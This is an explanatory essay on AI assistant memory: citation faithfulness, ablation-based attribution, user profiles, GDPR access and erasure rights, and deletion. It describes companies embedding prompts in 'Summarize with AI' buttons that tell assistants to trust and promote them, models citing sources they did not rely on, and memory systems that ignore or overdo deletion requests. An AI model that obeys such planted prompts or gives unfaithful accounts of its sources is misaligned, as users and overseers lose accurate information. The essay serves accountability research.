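Claude's reasoning explicitly mentioned who the user was in only 0.84% of trials. A developer inspecting the memory file would see a correct name and employer and have no reason to suspect that either had influenced the answer. The developer could test for the name's effect by replacing it with an invented one and repeating the question many times. The effect is probably negligible for people the model has never read about.

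### Whether the stated sources are the real ones

A sources list or an assistant's explanation for an answer can be wrong. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes a correct citation, which points to a document that supports the statement, from a faithful one, which points to a document the answer causally depended on. For example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany may cite a document because it matches the model's answer. Similarly, the memory "is vegetarian" might be listed as the source of a lentil recipe that the assistant would have suggested to anyone.

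Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model's citations change. They asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and it cited an article on Heath Ledger in its answer. They then added four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

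To find out how often the added words caused such a switch, they calculated

P(cites the passage | words added) − P(cites the passage | no words added).

The second term matters because the model may cite a passage even without the alteration. In one version of the test, the model cited the altered passage in 79% to 90% of cases, but before the change it had always cited the same passage for another sentence. In the main version, the model had not cited the passage for that statement before, so the second term was zero. The difference was 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Some of these switches may have been reasonable, because the added words were part of the answer and so gave the altered passage some evidence for it.

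Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B the same question with a relevant document and then an irrelevant one, and swapped activations between the two runs to see which ones controlled the citation. The decision to cite depended heavily on matching names, such as "Uganda" in both the question and the document. The activations where the model produced the answer were not among the most decisive. Citing therefore seems to be partly separate from answering, at least in this model and for simple factual questions, which may help explain why citations can be wrong.

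How much this matters for memory depends on how a product makes its sources list. If the model chooses the sources, it may list a chat about restaurants because the question was also about restaurants. If ordinary software copies the list from the retrieval step, the list should accurately show what the system fetched, but some of those items may not have affected the answer. OpenAI's list may also be incomplete. The planted errors in MemDoctor showed that a citation to the right record doesn't reveal which step damaged that record.

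Asking the assistant why it gave an answer is an unreliable alternative. Choi and colleagues trained a second model, a decoder, to answer questions about Llama 3.1 8B's activations. On real conversations, the decoder identified the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked Llama directly. The decoder's answer matched the gender Llama gave the user in later writing, such as a mock biography, 73% of the time. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) reports that a similar tool revealed a model's use of hints that the model did not disclose when asked.

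Models can sometimes report on their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researchers inserted a known concept into a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. In some situations, the model detected the concept and named it. The researchers could check its report because they had inserted the concept themselves, but someone who has only the conversation cannot tell an accurate report from an invented explanation.

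### Measuring a memory's effect by removing it

A developer who can see the probabilities a model assigns to its words doesn't have to rely on its explanations. *AttriBoT* (2024) defines the influence of a source *s* on a response as the fall in the response's log-probability when *s* is missing:

influence(*s*) = log P(response | question, all sources) − log P(response | question, all sources except *s*).

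Suppose the only relevant memory about the woman who now eats fish is "is vegetarian". The model recommends the vegetable pasta with a probability of 0.57 when this memory is in the prompt and 0.15 when it is not. The memory's influence is ln(0.57/0.15) ≈ 1.34, which is a large effect.

Now suppose the prompt also contains "cooks meat-free and fish-free meals", which raises the probability to 0.60.

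| Memories removed | Probability of pasta | Influence of what was removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | – |
| "Is vegetarian" | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| "Cooks meat-free and fish-free meals" | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.15 | 1.39 |

Each of the two memories seems harmless when removed alone, because the other makes up for its loss. Together they make the wrong recommendation four times as likely. *MeClear* (2026) therefore measures the contributions of groups of memories, to catch both this kind of redundancy and memories that do harm only in combination.

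The Shapley value, a standard way to divide the credit, averages a memory's effect over every order in which the memories could be added. "Is vegetarian" adds 1.34 if it comes first and 0.03 if it comes second, for an average of about 0.68. The other memory gets about 0.70. These scores correctly show that both memories are influential, but they don't predict the effect of a repair. Deleting only one memory would still leave the pasta at 0.57 or 0.58.

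Testing every combination of memories soon becomes impractical. With 20 memories, removing one at a time takes 21 calculations, while testing all combinations takes more than a million. *ContextCite* (2024) instead removes random groups of sources and scores each source so that the sum of the remaining scores predicts the effect of a removal. This needs far less computation, but a simple sum can't fully represent two memories that duplicate each other.

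A low score can also mean that the model didn't need the memory because its training already favoured the same answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule that treats a source as covered mainly by the model's own knowledge if its share of the total positive influence is smaller than an equal split would give it. That conclusion would be wrong if a duplicate had hidden the source's effect.

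Users of commercial assistants normally have to compare answers, as in the memory-off test, rather than probabilities. *ConMem* (2026) also compares answers, using a model to judge separately whether the memory changed the answer and whether the answer improved, because an answer can get better or worse by chance.

The choice of comparison can change the diagnosis. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a simulated user made a passing remark that suggested anxiety about numbers, and the assistant wrote its own notes on the chat. Depending on the model, between 78% and 100% of the notes recorded the remark as something to remember. Gemini's later answers left out important information 14 percentage points more often than in the study's baseline, but they did so 11 points more often even after the same chat without the remark. Someone who compared only the chat containing the remark with the baseline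 would have attributed the whole increase to the note about anxiety, although most of it also occurred after the chat without the remark. Only DeepSeek showed a clear additional effect of the remark.

### Personalisation in weights and vectors

Removing a memory requires a memory that someone can identify. Some systems instead train a small set of extra weights for each user. The most common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the model's original weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

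*W*(user) = *W* + *sBA*,

where *s* controls the strength of the change. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a typical small version of *A* and *B* would contain 65,536 numbers in total. *Small Is Enough* (2026) uses this method to make AI-edited text sound like a particular person, and these numbers are all that its training changes and stores for the user. A person can't read them to find out why the model thinks she dislikes semicolons.

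This design also has no retrieval step that could leave out a preference. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) describes an earlier system that applies the same fitted weights to all of a user's queries. If the weights had picked up the woman's diet in training, they could affect suggestions for her brother's dinner as easily as for her own. A developer could switch off the extra weights to see whether they caused the salmon suggestion, but testing the influence of one message would require retraining the weights without it.

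Recommendation systems often represent a user as a vector, a list of numbers. Ma, Lopes and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distilling Long-Tail User Behavior into Scalable Embeddings for Job Search* that the job site Indeed condenses long histories of behaviour into compact vectors because its live systems have to score huge numbers of jobs within milliseconds. Speed is a good reason to use vectors, but they give someone who gets unsuitable job listings no entry to correct.

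Some systems convert readable text into a form that users can't read. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) turns a written user profile into a vector, from which a second network generates LoRA weights. A user could edit the profile, and the system could generate new weights in one step. But the profile still wouldn't show whether the weights had retained a detail such as "eats fish since August".

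The ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude memory features described earlier work mainly with text, so private weights and vectors matter more in research systems and recommenders. They could become a greater concern in assistants if developers adopt them to save space in the prompt.

### A readable profile as the only route

Developers could avoid many of these problems by design. The proposal for recommenders mentioned earlier, *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, would make a readable summary the sole basis for personalisation. If *D* is the user's past data, *T* the text of the profile, *q* the current request and *a* the answer, the requirement is

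P(*a* | *q*, *T*, *D*) = P(*a* | *q*, *T*).

A readable profile captures all the influence of past data on an answer only if two users with different histories but identical profiles would have the same chance of getting each possible answer to the same request. This is a much stronger condition than having a memory page. ChatGPT's memory summary doesn't meet it, because the assistant can also use past chats and details that the summary omits.

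Experiments with recommenders suggest that a natural-language user profile can be useful and that editing it can change the recommendations. In *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024), researchers chose 200 users whose profiles expressed no preference for a given feature, and had a model rewrite the profiles to say that the users liked it. Every feature tested became more prominent in the top ten recommendations, without any retraining. The edits were simulated and only added preferences, so the experiment doesn't show whether real users would have liked the new recommendations, or whether deleting a preference works equally well. The researchers also note that two people may mean different things by a word such as "comedy".

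Readability doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) tests what it describes as the core claim of the 2024 study, that text profiles can predict preferences at least as well as full review histories. *Learning Pluralistic User Preferences through Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuned Summaries* (2025) reports that readable summaries made a model 3% to 10% better at predicting which answers a given user would prefer.

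Assistants also have to recall specific facts, and relying on summaries can make them considerably worse at this. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, the system answered fewer questions correctly with summaries than with raw conversation when it used the best search method. A film recommender doesn't need the date of a user's dental appointment, but an assistant that has dropped the date from the profile can't answer a question about it. A longer profile would keep more of these details but would be harder for the user to check.

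If past data can reach an answer only through the profile, the user can rule out hidden entries and old chats as influences. A deleted fact can't return unless the system writes it into the profile again, and the developer can reproduce the personalised part of the prompt from that one document. For this to be true, the system must keep past data from entering through search, connected apps, training or the choice of which documents to fetch.

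The guarantee doesn't cover whether the profile is true or whether the model will apply it sensibly. "Eats fish" could still lead the model to suggest salmon for the brother who loves lamb. The model could also infer a trait from the current message, recognise a famous name, or combine harmless details in the profile into a conclusion that the user never sees. If developers train the profile writer only to improve predictions, it may learn to use phrases that affect the model in ways a human reader wouldn't expect.

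To test whether the profile is the only way past data reaches the model, a developer can create two accounts with very different histories, give both the same profile, and ask each the same questions many times in fresh chats. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, past data is reaching the model some other way.

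## Using visible memory to hold providers to account

A developer fixing an error can often work from a probable answer about which step failed, because if the first repair doesn't work, they can try another. Holding a provider to account requires proof of who is responsible. Suppose the woman who eats fish told her assistant in May that her husband is allergic to shellfish. In October it orders him a prawn curry, and he ends up in hospital. If she complains, the company may reply that she never mentioned the allergy or that she deleted the entry herself, so she will need evidence that it can't simply deny.

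If one company runs all five steps, she may not need to know which one failed, because that company is responsible either way. The faulty step matters more when several companies share the work. If a restaurant app gets its memory system from one supplier and its language model from another, each supplier can blame the other.

Who created an entry also matters. *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes more than 50 prompts that Microsoft researchers found in February 2026. 31 companies had embedded them in "Summarize with AI" buttons to tell assistants to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. A user might find such an entry on a memory page, but she couldn't tell who had put it there unless the page showed where it came from.

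Accountability needs four things:

- a complete record, so that nothing that influenced the answer is missing;
- access for someone other than the provider;
- a remedy, such as a correction or deletion that takes effect, or compensation;
- a history that the provider can't silently change.

### What audits of advertising pages found

ChatGPT's visible memory does not meet the first requirement, because its summary and sources list may both be incomplete. Even with memory switched off, OpenAI still makes limited use of personal context for safety and security in rare, high-risk situations.

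Outsiders can test how complete a user-visible memory page is by comparing it with what the system does. Researchers did the same in the 2010s with the pages where Google and Facebook listed what they had inferred about people for advertising.

In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015), Amit Datta, Michael Carl Tschantz and Anupam Datta studied Google's Ad Settings page. Their program, AdFisher, randomly divided simulated browsers into groups, made the groups behave differently in one respect, and compared their ads and settings pages. Across 21 experiments, 17,370 simulated browsers collected more than 600,000 ads. When one group visited websites about substance abuse, its ads changed but its settings page did not. Removing an interest in dating from the page did reduce the number of dating ads.

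In another experiment, the researchers set the gender on the page to male for one group and female for the other. Ads for a coaching service that promoted highly paid jobs appeared 1,852 times in the male group and 318 times in the female group. The researchers could not tell whether Google, the advertiser or competition from other advertisers had caused the difference, so they could not say who should explain it.

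Athanasios Andreou and colleagues tested two Facebook displays in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018). The "Why am I seeing this?" button resembled ChatGPT's sources list, and the Ad Preferences page resembled its memory summary. A browser extension recorded what 35 volunteers saw, and the researchers bought ads aimed at these volunteers, so they knew the true targeting criteria. Each explanation named at most one of the characteristics the advertiser had selected, usually the most common one. The preferences page left out information from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data.

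Both companies have since replaced or changed these pages, so the results don't describe their current products. They also don't prove that memory pages have the same gaps. But the method would work well for memory pages too. An auditor could mention a shellfish allergy in only one group of accounts, much as in the two-account test described earlier, and check whether that group's answers changed while its memory pages didn't.

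Assigning responsibility should be easier with an assistant than with advertising, where rival advertisers bid for each space. Measuring the effect would be harder, because a program can count ads, but someone has to judge whether two differently worded answers differ in substance.

### What European law lets a user demand

Users in the European Union don't have to rely on the memory page, because Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, normally within a month. The EDPB (2025), the board of EU data protection authorities, says the right is meant to let people check that the data is accurate and lawfully used, which makes it easier to request correction or erasure. The people who donated their ChatGPT records to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* had used this right to obtain them.

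Under the board's full guidelines, the right also covers data that a company has inferred from other data, so the entry "is learning French" counts even if the user never said it. If the data did not come from the person, the company must also provide any available information about its source. Whether this rule applies to something an assistant inferred from the user's own chats is debatable. If it does, the user would have a right to some information about where the entry came from.

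Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. Correcting a recorded allergy is simple, but correcting an inference is less so. In the 2017 Nowak case, about a trainee accountant's exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that the accuracy of data depends on its purpose. The examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data, but he could not use the right of correction to change his wrong answers. By similar reasoning, a provider might have to correct "is learning French" if it is false, but might defend "may be interested in French" as an accurate record of a guess. The law on such memory entries is unsettled.

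The right to an explanation is narrower than the right to a copy. Under Article 15, people can demand meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions, mainly those with legal or similarly significant effects. In February 2025, the Court ruled on the case of a customer who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the company had to explain clearly the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone was not enough. A dinner suggestion would rarely be significant enough to trigger this right, but a user could still ask for any personal data in stored prompts or retrieval logs, subject to limits that protect trade secrets and other people. If the provider had kept that data, she would have some of the evidence needed to tell a retrieval fault from a generation fault.

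The best-known regulatory decisions about chatbots concern what models produce about people, rather than what assistants store about their users. ITPro's *ChatGPT needs ‘right to be forgotten’ tools to survive, Italian regulators demand* describes the Italian regulator's order that OpenAI let people have false information about them changed. OpenAI now has a request form for removing personal data from ChatGPT's responses. The law firm VISCHER reports the Hamburg data protection authority's view that a language model contains no personal data, and that rights of access and correction therefore don't apply to the model itself. A memory store is a much easier case because it contains readable statements attached to a user's account, so a provider could hardly use the Hamburg argument to withhold them.

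Under the GDPR, a user can also complain to a data protection authority, which can order the company to hand over the information needed to investigate. Courts can award compensation for damage that a breach causes, though the woman would have to show that the breach led to the prawn curry.

### Proposed limits on requests for evidence

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to the campaign group EDRi (2026), the proposal would let companies refuse, delay or charge for access requests on grounds such as abuse or excessiveness.

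This could affect a user who wants evidence for a claim. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that a patient could demand a free copy of his dental records even if he wanted them for a case against the dentist. Under the proposal, a company might object that such a request had nothing to do with data protection.

*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposed rules to four past cases. In one, six Uber drivers asked for their data and for information about how the company's systems matched, priced and rated them. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court ordered Uber to disclose specified data and explain certain automated decisions. The study concluded that similar results would be harder to get under the new rules, because workers might have to make narrower requests or fight refusals in court.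 Assistant users would face the same difficulty, since the provider holds most of the records.

The proposal is not yet law. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, had dropped several of the largest changes, including those to automated decisions. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They kept the current definition of personal data, but negotiations on the final text must wait until the European Parliament also has a position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

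### Whether deletion reaches the copies

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their data erased on certain grounds, for example when they withdraw the consent its use depended on. An assistant may have copied a fact into summaries, profiles and search indexes, so deleting the original message may not remove it. With ChatGPT's controls, users have to find each place where a fact appears.

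Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), planted secret codes in 50 chat histories and had a system extract key facts from them as notes. With the model Gemma 3 12B, questions designed to extract the codes succeeded in 21% of cases, both before any deletion and after the researchers deleted only the original messages. Recovery fell to zero when they rewrote the notes from cleaned messages, removed the notes, or blacked out the codes in every copy.

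*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) compared each system with an identical one that had never received the secret, because a correct guess could look like a failed deletion. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, a single question recovered the secret in about two-thirds of cases after the original message was deleted. The systems that had never received the secret did not produce it in any case. The high recovery rate isn't surprising, because the summaries in this test copied the messages word for word.

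A second, harder experiment left only the parts of the secret, in separate records, and a public rule for combining them. Models rebuilt the secret exactly in 62% to 99% of cases, although searching the memory store for the exact secret would have found nothing.

When the researchers used provenance in the main test to find and rebuild every summary that drew on the deleted message, they recovered no secrets afterwards. However, the benchmark recorded provenance perfectly, and real systems may not.

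*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) considers a stronger attacker, who obtains all the stored files and the system's current encryption keys. After ordinary deletion, this attacker could recover 70 of 71 planted secrets. Encrypting each record with its own key, and destroying the key of the deleted message, still left 67 secrets recoverable, because the model had repeated them in entries with other keys. The paper's system, Linera, makes each entry's key depend on the keys of everything the model read when writing that entry. Destroying a message's key therefore also makes every entry derived from that message unreadable. With Linera, the attacker recovered none of the secrets.

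Linera also erases entries that had nothing to do with the secret, if the model had merely seen the secret while writing them. If an entry draws on *f* messages and users delete a random share *p* of all messages, the entry's chance of surviving is about

(1 − *p*)^*f*.

When users delete 1% of messages, an entry based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, while one based on 100 has a 37% chance. In the paper's largest test, deleting 1% of messages erased 73% of entries when the system wrote them from whole sessions and earlier summaries, but only 3.8% when it wrote them from four messages at a time. Using short passages also led to better answers, even before any deletion. It makes provenance more precise too, since each entry traces back to only a few messages.

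The ability to delete a fact doesn't help if a system ignores requests to do so. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems with 135 conversational requests to forget information. None fully carried out more than 1.5% of them. The test was strict, because a request passed only if the system stopped revealing the information under five kinds of attack, kept unrelated facts and could still learn similar ones. But the systems often failed at the first step. A basic search system, for example, stored the request to forget as another message. Others deleted or withheld too much. With one model, LangMem lost the user's street address, which nobody had asked it to forget.

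These studies used invented secrets and mostly open systems, so we can't infer from their rates how often ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude fails to delete something. CJR reports some direct evidence on commercial products. In July 2025, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US policy group, found that they sometimes deleted memories on request and at other times restored deleted ones.

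Asking an assistant whether it has forgotten something is a poor way to check that the information was deleted. *MemCut* (2026) measured how often a system's normal search missed information that the same model could recover from the stored evidence. In one system, the search missed 5–9% of this information before deletion and 76–82% of what remained after a cleanup guided by a language model, because the cleanup had mainly removed what the search could find. A regulator who wants to verify a deletion therefore needs access to the memory store.

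### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

The woman with the allergic husband has the opposite problem, because she needs the old records to be kept. If an update in June deleted the entry about his allergy, today's memory page won't show that it ever existed. A version history would, but the provider normally controls that too. Her own dated exports would help, although the provider could say she had edited them.

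A hash chain would make silent changes detectable. A hash function H turns text into a short fingerprint that is different for practically any other text. Each record *r* gets a fingerprint that also covers the one before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ).

If she received the latest fingerprint in May, the company could not later remove the allergy entry and still produce a history that matched the fingerprint. Somebody outside the company has to hold the fingerprint, because otherwise the company could recalculate the whole chain. The method shows only that the history hasn't changed since May, not that the system recorded her message correctly.

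A permanent history conflicts with the right to erasure. Ameur and colleagues found an example in Mem0, which keeps a database of changes to each memory. When they deleted three memories containing planted secrets, Mem0 wrote the old text into this database, and all three secrets remained in the stored files. The same database that would let a developer explain a bad update had kept the text a user wanted deleted. Full traces would keep even more, including prompts that combine facts from many conversations.

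Short retention periods limit this risk but can also destroy evidence. OpenAI says it may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging. Such a log would no longer cover an error from June that caused harm in October.

As a compromise, the provider can encrypt each version of an entry, chain fingerprints of the encrypted text, and destroy the key when the user asks for deletion. The history would still show that an entry had existed and when it changed, but nobody could read the entry's contents. The user would lose that evidence too, so she should request a copy first. Article 18 of the GDPR also lets her ask the provider to keep data without using it while she disputes its accuracy, or when she needs it for a legal claim.

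### Control for users, or work for users

Joshi (2025) argues in *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough* that memory should be a "governance surface", a place where companies, policymakers and civil society can give people more control over AI safety. Users know their own lives best, and most people can understand a list of remembered facts far more easily than a model's weights or training data. Users could test different settings and decide how much risk to accept. Joshi would also like them to be able to limit a memory to one purpose, such as using health conversations only for health advice.

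Joshi's experience shows how far products were from this in 2025. She could see several entries in ChatGPT's memory recording that she wanted questions one at a time, but she could not make it follow them reliably.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that seeing a system is not enough to hold it to account. Information changes little if nobody has the power to act on it. Disclosure can also hide things, for example by burying important details among trivial ones, and it can leave individuals to find problems and protect themselves. Ananny and Crawford think accountability has to cover the whole arrangement of people and technology, including who made which choices. A memory page might show the entry about shellfish, but not the company's decision to retrieve only six notes or to tell the model to use memory whenever possible.

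The concern about leaving the work to individuals applies strongly to editable memory. CJR counted "You're in control" five times in OpenAI's documentation on memory. A company that gives people an edit button can suggest that an uncorrected error is partly the user's fault. But most people rarely check such pages, and some don't know they exist. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey of 963 American Facebook users, 74% had not known that Facebook kept a list of their interests and traits for advertisers. Under the GDPR, the company remains responsible for keeping personal data accurate, and for being able to demonstrate that it does so, even when users can edit the data themselves.

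Joshi accepts that user control needs other safeguards and broader oversight, so the two arguments are compatible. Memory pages are a good way for people to correct their own assistants, but they show each person only one account, and a company can treat one wrong entry as an isolated mistake. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* compared many donors' records and found a pattern that no donor could have found on their own memory page. It reports that 28% of the memories contained information that the GDPR classes as sensitive, which CJR says goes against OpenAI's own privacy policy.
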